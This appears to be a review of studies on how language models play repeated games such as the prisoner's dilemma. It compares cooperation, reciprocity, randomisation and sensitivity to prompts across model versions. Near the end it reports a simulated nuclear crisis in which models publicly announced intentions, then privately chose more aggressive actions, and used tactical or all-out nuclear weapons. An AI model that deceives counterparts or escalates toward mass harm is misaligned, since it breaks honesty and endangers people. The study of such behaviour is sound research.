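In a rough check using the 25 published rates, grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in cooperation. Seven groups of the same sizes with randomly assigned models would account for about 25 per cent on average. Grouping the models only by which of the two experiments they were in accounts for 36 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent by chance, so developer is not obviously the better predictor. The experiments differ in both model size and partners, and this check doesn't show which of the two matters.

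Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the first experiment, cooperated in 39.8 per cent of its moves, while the four larger Claude models cooperated in 69.0 to 71.5 per cent. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But the models' partners could also explain much of the difference, because they had cooperated in only 50 per cent of the rounds that Haiku was responding to, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.6.

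After round one, Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time when its partner had just cooperated and 5.1 per cent when its partner had just defected. At those rates, Haiku would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time, instead of 37, if its partners had been as cooperative as Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.6's rate, calculated the same way, is 68 per cent, so the gap falls from 31 points to 17. This adjustment may overcorrect, because a model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation from partners like tit-for-tat. Still, a good part of the gap could come from the choice of partners.

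### Changes between generations

Comparisons within a line of models are safer, since each line below stayed within one experiment. The figures are cooperation rates in per cent.

| Model line | Older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o mini 50.3, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5, GPT-5 Mini 6.3 |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1, GPT-5 Nano 1.5 |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7, GPT-5.3 23.0, GPT-5.4 48.4 |
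| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3, Gemini 2.5 28.5, Gemini 3 56.8 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2, Gemini 3.1 35.7 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0, Claude 4.6 70.9 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4, Claude 4.6 71.5 |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative and Google's Flash models much more so. Affonso presents these as the two companies' trajectories, but their larger models moved in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. In both cases the confidence intervals don't overlap, even though each model played fewer than a hundred cooperation games. Claude barely changed, but the table covers only one small step between versions.

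GPT-4o mini defected in 49.7 per cent of its moves and GPT-5 Mini in 93.7 per cent, so a company upgrading from the first to the second would get a model that defects about 1.9 times as often, not 33 times more often, as Affonso warns. The figure of 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate by that of GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model. The change would still matter to anyone who relied on the old behaviour, because cooperation would fall from 50 to 6 per cent.

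*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) also compares models of different sizes. In its game, players take turns to take or pass, and taking ends the game and gives the taker 75 per cent of the money. In a version that splits the money equally if nobody takes it, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4 Nano took it almost every time. The study suggests that OpenAI may have corrected its models for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user. But GPT-5.4 Nano is also a smaller model, and the size difference alone could explain the change.

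### The last round

Backward induction predicts defection in the last round of a game of known length, but people still cooperate there about 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Here is how often some of Affonso's models cooperated in ten-round games, in per cent:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
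| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso groups the models into three types. Terminal cooperators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, still cooperate in the last round of most games. Strategic exploiters, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate until round nine and then defect. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate about 2 per cent of the time or less from the start.

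The types do not match the companies very well. GPT-4.1's cooperation drops in the last round almost exactly as Gemini 3 Pro's does, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's falls by nearly half.

Affonso interprets Claude's pattern as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake. A simpler explanation is that Claude plays something like tit-for-tat, which ignores when the game ends and so cooperates in the last round if its partner cooperated in the round before. Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves and 4.5 per cent of their defections. If 59 per cent of its partners cooperated in round nine, those rates would produce the 57 per cent cooperation rate in round ten. That share is plausible, since its partners cooperated 72 per cent of the time across the first nine rounds and Opus's own rate was falling. Affonso concedes that these models may not apply backward induction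 to cooperation.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines the last round with more uniform partners. Models played 20 rounds against programs described to them as people from an online pool. Some programs were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating while earning more than it did.

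Against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 final rounds and GPT-5.2 in none. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 55 of 90, which conflicts with Affonso's claim that the newest Google models universally defect at the end. The two studies used different prompts, and de Melo and colleagues ran Gemini with a high level of reasoning, so it isn't clear what caused the difference.

Models generally defected in the last round against extortionate partners. Claude's last-round cooperation therefore seems to depend on the partner's earlier behavior, as tit-for-tat's would. A simple preference for cooperating doesn't easily explain this. Claude might value reciprocity for its own sake, or it might be continuing a habit that worked for 19 rounds. It can evidently compare payoffs, since it cooperated in every round of a control game where cooperation always earned more. A single-round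 game would be a better test because it leaves no habit to continue. In the neutral single-round game from the previous section, the older Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated.

The three models' overall cooperation rates were also very close, at 56.7 per cent for Claude, 54.4 for GPT-5.2 and 52.3 for Gemini. The averages don't show that one of the models always defects at the end. A partner that knew it was playing Claude could safely defect in round 20, and one that knew it was playing GPT-5.2 would do well to defect first.

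### Reciprocity and forgiveness

Affonso also sorts models by how often they cooperate after a partner's cooperation and after a partner's defection. The main groups look like this:

| Group | Example | After cooperation, % | After defection, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocators | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grudge-holders | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Unconditional defectors | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 |
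| Anti-reciprocators | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 |

Several models fall between these groups. GPT-4o mini, for instance, cooperated 67.2 per cent of the time after cooperation and 18.3 per cent after defection, and Affonso calls it a moderate reciprocator.

Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders differ only in whether they forgive more or less than 3 per cent of defections. Gemini 3 Pro, a grudge-holder, forgave about 5 of 181, and Claude Opus 4.6, a strict reciprocator, forgave about 8 of 179, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 forgave only 1.5 per cent and meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator. Gemini 3 Flash is more clearly a grudge-holder, having forgiven about 6 of 1,875.

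Even a forgiveness rate of zero would not show that a model keeps defecting against a partner who has returned to cooperation. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect after every defection, but tit-for-tat resumes cooperating when the partner does. The strategies differ only in rounds where the partner has just cooperated after an earlier defection, and the two published rates don't isolate those rounds.

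Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate after cooperation, 77.5 per cent, is weak evidence of such grudges because it includes the last round, where the model always defected. If partners cooperated equally often throughout, leaving that round out would raise the figure to about 87 per cent, not far below Claude's.

Llama's result differs from the neutral test in the previous section, where the same model looked like generous tit-for-tat. Affonso shuffled the letters and their order, but the neutral test did not. This strengthens the suspicion that Llama was partly choosing a letter or a position in the neutral test, though the games differed in other ways too.

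### Compared with the 2025 tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with random endings in 2025. Their fingerprints separate cases by the model's own last move. Affonso's rates combine those cases, so a combined rate for the tournaments must lie between two of Payne and Alloui-Cros's figures. The table gives those figures as ranges, taken from the tournament with models from all three companies.

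| Model | Study | After partner cooperates, % | After partner defects, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 tournament | 65–99 | 40–63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Affonso | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Affonso | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 tournament | 16–99 | 9–15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Affonso | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Affonso | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2025 tournament | 32–100 | 16–47 |
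| GPT-4o mini | Affonso | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Affonso | 10.5 | 2.8 |

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and their forgiveness rates in the second fall within the ranges from the first. This is some evidence that the change of experiment alone doesn't produce large differences in forgiveness, although the ranges are wide.

Claude changed most in its response to defection. Claude 3 Haiku forgave at least 40 per cent of the time whatever the mix of cases, while every Claude model that Affonso tested forgave less than 9 per cent of defections. Gemini was unforgiving in both studies and became more so. OpenAI's small models went from frequent cooperation to almost none, even with partners who had just cooperated. The description of Claude as forgiving and OpenAI as trusting therefore fits the particular models of 2025 but not their successors.

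The newer Claude models also don't seem to play Forgiver, the strategy Claude Sonnet 4 used in the neutral test. Forgiver would cooperate about half the time against an opponent that always defects. Either Claude changed between versions or it plays differently when it knows the game has ten rounds.

### Similar words, different choices

To test whether models from the same company explain their moves in similar ways, Affonso compared 41,520 of the short texts that models and fixed strategies gave with their moves. The method counts the words in each text, gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection, and compresses the counts into 384 numbers. Averaging these numbers over a model's texts gives the model a position, and a silhouette score shows whether it is closer to models from its own company or to those from other companies. The score is close to 1 when a company's models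 form a tight, separate group, and negative when a model is closer to another company's models.

Across all companies the score was 0.001, so a model's wording generally had almost no relation to its developer. Anthropic was the exception, with an average of 0.48. Its models used words about fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as others did. OpenAI's models averaged −0.60, and GPT-4o mini's wording was closer to Claude Haiku's and Gemini's than to GPT-5 Nano's.

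This shows that Claude models write alike, but it doesn't mean they play alike. Claude Haiku 4.5 is in the same textual group as Claude Opus 4.6, even though their cooperation rates differ by more than 30 points. A shared writing style could produce the same clustering without a shared approach to strategy.

Affonso suggests that constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on written principles, gives its models more consistent tendencies than other companies' methods do. But Affonso acknowledges that the study can't identify the cause, because it compares only finished models and the companies also differ in their data, model sizes and much else. *Coopshift* (2026) can address that question more directly because it compares models at different stages of training, using 21 versions from seven open model families.

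### Can models choose at random?

Affonso takes the narrow spread in competitive games as a sign that all these models share a basic competence, and cites matching pennies as an example. In this game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. An observant opponent can beat any predictable player, so each player has to choose at random.

In a study of whether models can do this, Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open ones. The study uses a lopsided version of the game, with Row's prize first in each cell:

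| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

Here u is a base prize of 10, 100 or 1,000 dollars, and k is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, a larger k should change only Column's behaviour, even though it makes Top more tempting for Row. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects pu + 2(1 − p)u from Left and 2pu + (1 − p)u from Right. These are equal only when p is one half, and otherwise Column would always choose the better side. Column must likewise keep Row indifferent. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects qku + (1 − q)u from Top and qu + 2(1 − q)u from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k.

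The models did change how they played as Row. When k was 8 and they reasoned before answering, they chose Top between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the time. People did so 96 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios. The models often worked out the correct probabilities and then argued for one option anyway. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in all 20 of the replies Foster read from its play as Column.

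Even an average close to one half doesn't prove that a model is randomising. When k was 2, the three commercial models playing as Row chose whichever option came first in at least 348 of 360 replies. Foster put each option first equally often, so the average was near one half even though replies to any single prompt were almost never random. Affonso also shuffles the options, so a model that always picked the first one would appear to randomise well there too.

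In a simpler task, the models had no opponent and were told which probabilities to use. Over 960 decisions with unequal probabilities, a model following the instructions would have chosen the less likely option about 166 times. GPT-6 Luna chose it 6 times, and Claude and Gemini never did. Showing the models their earlier choices did not fix the problem. When they had this history and the probabilities were equal, five of the six switched options in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions, so an opponent could usually have guessed the next move.

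Access to a random number generator helped a great deal in this task, bringing all six models close to the stated probabilities. In the game itself, some models did not always use it. Gemini drew a number for every decision when k was 2 but for only 38 per cent when k was 8. An opponent who knew the models' patterns of play could still have earned about 4 to 14 per cent more than in equilibrium against four of the six. Against the other two, Claude and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

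These results support Affonso's finding that models resemble each other in competitive games, but not the idea that rational play explains the resemblance. All six models made the same mistake when playing as Row, to nearly the same degree.

They can still be good at exploiting patterns in other players' moves, which is a different skill from keeping patterns out of their own. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), models from Google and OpenAI played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs with exploitable patterns. The strongest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, won more often than people did.

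The difficulty with randomising also affects how to read a fingerprint. A model that forgives 47 per cent of defections, as GPT-4o mini did in one tournament, could be choosing at random or responding differently to different histories. Foster's results make the second explanation more likely, at least for models that reason before they answer.

### The newest models

There appears to be no comparable set of repeated cooperation games for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Foster's study includes GPT-6 Luna, but only in one-off games of pure conflict and in the randomising task. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) places the same model in a group game where someone has to clean up before apples will grow, but the prompt assigns it the role of a cooperator or a defector. Its moves therefore show how it follows a role, but not how it would play without one. Cooperation changed so much between earlier versions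 that the older figures are a poor basis for guessing how the newer models would play.

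## The same game with different payoffs, languages and descriptions

The same version of a model can play very differently when only the prompt changes. Multiplying every payoff by the same number should make no difference, but in one study it moved Grok from the least cooperative of five models to the most. Translating the prompt, or rewriting the description of the character a model plays, can also shift cooperation by tens of percentage points. Some tendencies survive such changes, so fingerprints aren't just artefacts of one prompt, but a cooperation rate measured with one prompt doesn't reliably predict how the same model will play with another.

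### Multiplying every payoff

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompt tells a story about a criminal interrogation and lists penalties, which the model should keep as low as possible:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
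| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| You defect | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a constant λ, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. This rescaling doesn't change what game theory predicts. Defecting saves 2λ if the partner cooperates and 4λ if the partner defects, so it is always the better choice in a single round. The threshold for cooperation in an indefinitely repeated game, (T − R)/(T − P), is 2λ/6λ, or one third, because λ cancels. The game also had a known last round, the tenth, so backward induction predicts defection throughout.

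Each model played 200 matches at each scale, divided equally among five languages. Here are the cooperation rates at seven of the ten scales, in per cent:

| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×0.25 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
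| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 |

GPT and Grok generally cooperated more as the numbers grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Gemini's rate went up and down without a clear trend. Claude hardly changed. Its highest and lowest rates were 8 points apart, and judging by the published confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a gap of about 5. Grok's rate moved by 64 points, but the average over all five models moved by only 15 because some of the changes cancelled out.

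A preference that doesn't scale with the payoffs, such as loyalty to the partner in the story, doesn't explain how GPT and Grok responded to larger penalties. It would outweigh a saving of 0.02 more easily than a saving of 2,000, so cooperation should fall as the penalties grow, but both models' cooperation rose. Grok's rate didn't rise steadily, though, since it dropped at ×100 and recovered at ×1,000.

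The models may instead be reacting to the printed numbers. Payoffs are less often written as decimals below 1 than as whole numbers, and the biggest changes came at the small scales. Grok's opening move, made before there was any history to respond to, varied by 76 points across the scales. Han and colleagues consider this and other explanations, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

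Every prompt also contained either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", so the rates in the table are averages over the two instructions. Qwen cooperated in 7 per cent of its moves under the cooperative instruction and 80 per cent under the selfish one, probably because "cooperative" can mean helping the police in an interrogation. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more under the selfish instruction, but Claude and Gemini did the opposite at the larger scales. Changing the units can therefore change the effect of an instruction as well as the average cooperation rate.

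### The language of the prompt

In an earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, many of the same researchers reached the stronger conclusion that the language of the prompt affects a model's strategy more than the choice of model does (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025).

To identify strategies, the researchers generated artificial match histories for always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay/lose-shift, and added random errors to some of them. They trained a small neural network to recognise which strategy had produced each history, and it was right about 94 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of the moves were errors. They then applied the network to the language models' matches and kept those where it gave one strategy a probability above 90 per cent. If other strategies would have produced the same moves, they used a set of rules to add those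 labels too.

"Win-stay, lose-shift" was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels were mostly "always cooperate" (31.7 per cent) and "win-stay, lose-shift" (29.6 per cent). Mistral Large's labels were the most evenly spread, ranging from 29.9 per cent for "tit-for-tat" to 19.7 per cent for "always defect". GPT-4o had the lowest share of "always defect", at 10.2 per cent.

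These labels are less informative than the classifier's accuracy suggests. The 94 per cent accuracy applies to players that use one of the four strategies, and the classifier has no label for any other strategy. When Han and colleagues used a similar classifier on their newer matches, it gave about 95 per cent of its tit-for-tat labels and 97 per cent of its win-stay, lose-shift labels to matches that none of the four strategies fitted exactly.

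The evidence that language matters more than the model is also weak. Huynh and colleagues report that Arabic and Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional defection and that the order of the languages was similar for every model. A consistent order shows that language affects the models in the same direction, but not how large the effect is. Their appendix also reports the reverse, with English producing the most defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation. In the abstract, they claim only that language effects are "at times" as strong as differences between models.

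Han and colleagues used the payoff-scaling data to calculate how much of the variation in cooperation came from each factor, across all 250 combinations of model, language and payoff scale. The model accounted for 45.4 per cent and language for 1.5 per cent. Differences in how the models responded to language accounted for a further 17.0 per cent, and differences in how they responded to payoff scale for 17.9 per cent. The exact shares depend on which five models they chose, but language clearly did not dominate.

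It still had large effects on some models. These are the cooperation rates with the original penalties, in per cent:

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 | 37 | 26 | 69 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86 | 55 | 50 | 49 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74 | 78 | 81 | 70 | 83 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42 | 37 | 45 | 43 | 40 |
| Grok 4.20 | 88 | 80 | 99 | 54 | 84 |

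Claude cooperated least in Vietnamese, the language in which Grok cooperated most. If all models picked up the same cultural values from Vietnamese text, this difference would be hard to explain.

Some of the differences between languages may come from a mistake in the prompts. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but then tell the model to maximise its reward, an error in the original templates that the researchers deliberately kept. The English, French and Vietnamese prompts don't have this error, yet GPT-5.4 Nano's rate still fell from 86 per cent in English to 50 per cent in Vietnamese. Each figure comes from 40 matches.

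Han and colleagues also found that in all five models, the next move depended more on the model's own last move than on its partner's. However, the researchers pooled matches with the cooperative and selfish instructions. If a model nearly always cooperates under one instruction and nearly always defects under the other, its last move will predict its next one very well in the pooled data, even if the model ignores that move when choosing.

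### Predicting choices under a new description

Researchers can also keep the payoffs and the language the same and change the story around them. According to *Same Game, Different Story*, a 2026 benchmark, models cooperate 30.7 percentage points more when the prompts describe sharing between friends than when they describe business. That figure covers three models and four games, and was reconstructed from published rates rather than measured in new experiments. Changing the story is also a less clean test than multiplying the payoffs, because someone who cares about their friends has a reason to choose differently in the two stories.

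Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, developed a way to measure how far findings from some descriptions of a decision apply to others. They used seven games that each last one round, including the dictator game, in which one player simply decides how much money to give another. The method works like this:

1. Write 40 descriptions of the same game that differ only in the story and style.
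2. Vary the payoffs within each description, and record the model's choices many times.
3. Select some of the descriptions as sources. Fit a linear regression that predicts the model's choice from the payoffs alone.
4. Take a description that was not among the sources, and fit a second regression to 70 per cent of its data.
5. Use both regressions to predict the choices in the remaining 30 per cent, and measure how much their results differ.

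If the story makes no difference, the two regressions should give nearly the same predictions. The researchers measure the gap with the total variation distance between two distributions, P and Q, of predicted and actual choices:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|.

The sum covers every combination of a predicted and an actual choice, with similar predictions grouped together. If the source regression predicts an equal split in every case, while the other regression predicts an equal split in 60 per cent of cases and a gift of one third in the rest, the distance is 0.4. When the predictions are scored on any scale from 0 to 1, the two average scores can differ by at most this distance.

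The average distance was 0.349 across four models. It was 0.308 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.325 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.328 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.437 for Gemma 3 12B, so the larger Llama did no better than the smaller one. The differences between games were greater:

| Game | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 0.052 |
| Beauty contest, in which players guess a number based on others' guesses | about 0.20 |
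| Two-player games with a payoff table | about 0.20 |
| Public goods game | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.480 |
| Dictator game | 0.525 |
| Trust game | 0.525 |

The story mattered most in games about fairness, trust or contributing to a group, which are the games researchers use to measure how cooperative a model is.

However, a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that choices changed a lot, because the measure captures how often predictions fall into different groups but not how far apart those groups are. A second analysis by Dong and colleagues suggests a more modest effect, so the description may change choices often but only slightly. Adding the description the model had read to a regression increased the share of variation explained by only 7.6 percentage points when the model answered directly, and 3.4 points when it reasoned first.

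Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. The distance fell most in games with a payoff table, by about 80 per cent. It rose by 21 per cent in the ultimatum game, perhaps because the models elaborated on whatever ideas of fairness the story suggested. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, had distances of 0.049 for both lotteries and games with a payoff table, and 0.129 for the beauty contest. The researchers didn't test it on the four social games, where knowing whether better reasoning helps would have been most useful.

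### Persona format, framing and memory format

The experiments of Dong and colleagues covered single decisions, but in a repeated game, a small change in one move can affect every later round. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* measures this in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs. Its authors, Ye, Cao and colleagues, changed one of three things at a time:

- Persona format: the character the model plays appears in plain, descriptive or tabular form.
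- Framing: the instructions are neutral, moral or about risk.
- Memory format: past rounds appear as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98.2 per cent of moves with the plain persona and 23.0 per cent with the descriptive one. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions of each feature, in percentage points:

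| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Memory format | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

All the persona effects were statistically significant. The framing effect was not significant for Gemini, and the memory effect was significant only for GPT-5.2. Memory format therefore seems to matter little, which is reassuring when comparing fingerprints across studies that present past rounds differently. The persona result is harder to interpret, because it's difficult to lengthen a character description without adding emphasis or new reasons to defect.

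To test whether interaction amplifies the effect, the researchers also had each model play against tit-for-tat, a random player, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Switching from the plain to the descriptive persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against these programs, compared with 75.2 against a copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude (by 46.2 points) and Gemini (by 28.7), but smaller for DeepSeek (by 8.8).

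Some amplification is to be expected when two copies of a model play each other. Both have the new persona and both may retaliate, so a few extra defections can end cooperation for the rest of the match. Of the four programs, only tit-for-tat responds to what the model does. Tests against fixed strategies can therefore badly underestimate how much a change of prompt will matter when models interact.

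### Tendencies that persist

Some models were much steadier than others. At every scale in the payoff-scaling study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated at least 68 per cent of the time, while Claude and Qwen stayed below 50 per cent. DeepSeek's cooperation rate moved by less than 9 percentage points in each of the three tests of persona, framing and memory.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) found that several models kept cooperating even where people mostly stop. It compared five small open models with people from an earlier experiment, who had played 100 rounds with either the same partner or changing partners. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners, as you would expect, since a partner you won't meet again can't reward you for cooperating.

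Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, both with a fixed partner and with changing partners. Gemma 7B cooperated 93 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 88 per cent with changing partners, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87 per cent in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi Mini's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

This is evidence of a persistent tendency, though not necessarily a tendency to cooperate. The models had to answer with a single letter, B for blue or Y for yellow, and the cooperative option was always blue and listed first. They may have preferred the letter B or the first option, as Llama 3.3 70B may have done in the test by Pal and colleagues.

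The comparison with people is also imperfect. In the condition with changing partners, the prompt described a changing opponent and left out the history, but the model actually played against an agent without memory. Each model also played only one 100-round trial per condition, so it's unclear how much Phi's rate would vary across trials.

Even if the cooperation is genuine, not responding to a change can be a weakness. In theory, the scale of the payoffs should not affect a model's choices, but whether it will meet its partner again is strategically important.

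### A simulated nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, who ran the 2025 tournaments with Alloui-Cros, has since tested whether models also have distinctive styles in a much richer setting. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

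In each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The program scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

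Payne describes three styles:

- Claude was a "calculating hawk". It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, then went further than announced once the conflict became nuclear. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war.
- GPT-5.2 was "Jekyll and Hyde", restrained in games without a deadline and aggressive in games with one.
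- Gemini was "the madman". Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, which it did once.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that meant making a concession, even when it was losing.

Some scenarios had a deadline and others did not, and the results looked very different. These are the wins and losses in games between different models:

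| | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

These numbers are small, and if a deadline made no difference to GPT-5.2, its six wins would still split at least this unevenly about 6 per cent of the time. The change in its actions is clearer. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, while Claude's stayed at around 850. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of those without one. It also reached all-out nuclear war twice, though both times an accident raised its chosen action to that level.

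Still, the deadline may not be the cause, because the scenarios differed in more than their time limits. One was about the survival of a regime, for example, and another was about an alliance. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the models' behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to make the deadline the better explanation. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline was the cause.

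In *Shall we play a game?*, a blog post about the study, Payne (2026) says that the three styles resemble those in his earlier tournaments. The resemblance is loose, because Claude, the hawk in the simulation, was the most forgiving model in the tournaments, and Gemini retaliated too predictably in them to be called a madman.

A closer parallel is GPT-5.2's last-round defection against generous partners in de Melo and colleagues' games. In both settings, the model became more aggressive near a known endpoint.

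#### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), League and Dawson question what such simulations show about the models. They had AI players lead two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

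League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They credit Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie with an alternative explanation, that the models learned from texts that discuss deterrence and coercion much more than de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their simulation also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It initially set no goals, and it let players describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

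The objection is strongest against general claims that language models are prone to nuclear escalation. It is weaker against claims about differences between models, because Payne's three models played under the same rules and chose from the same list of actions. But those differences could change if the players had other goals, just as the ranking of the five models in the payoff-scaling study changed with the size of the payoffs.

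## Changing play with instructions, messages and information about the partner

Researchers have also changed prompts to see whether they could make models forgive, take turns or cooperate. They asked models to predict a partner's move, told them how similar the partner was, let them exchange messages, and gave them characters to play. Some changes had very large effects. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, six of nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating when the prompt gave a high enough score for their similarity to the partner. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that extra information in the prompt can influence models' play relatively easily. But the same words often affect one model and not another, and sometimes they push two models in opposite directions.

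### Forgiveness and turn-taking in GPT-4

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 played ten-round games with two options. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results show how a prompt can change play but not how current models play.

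In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator scored 10, and the cooperator scored 0. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated. With a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times, as grim trigger would. Because the program never retaliated, GPT-4 scored 90 points, compared with 72 if it had kept cooperating, but the two players' combined score fell from 154 to 100.

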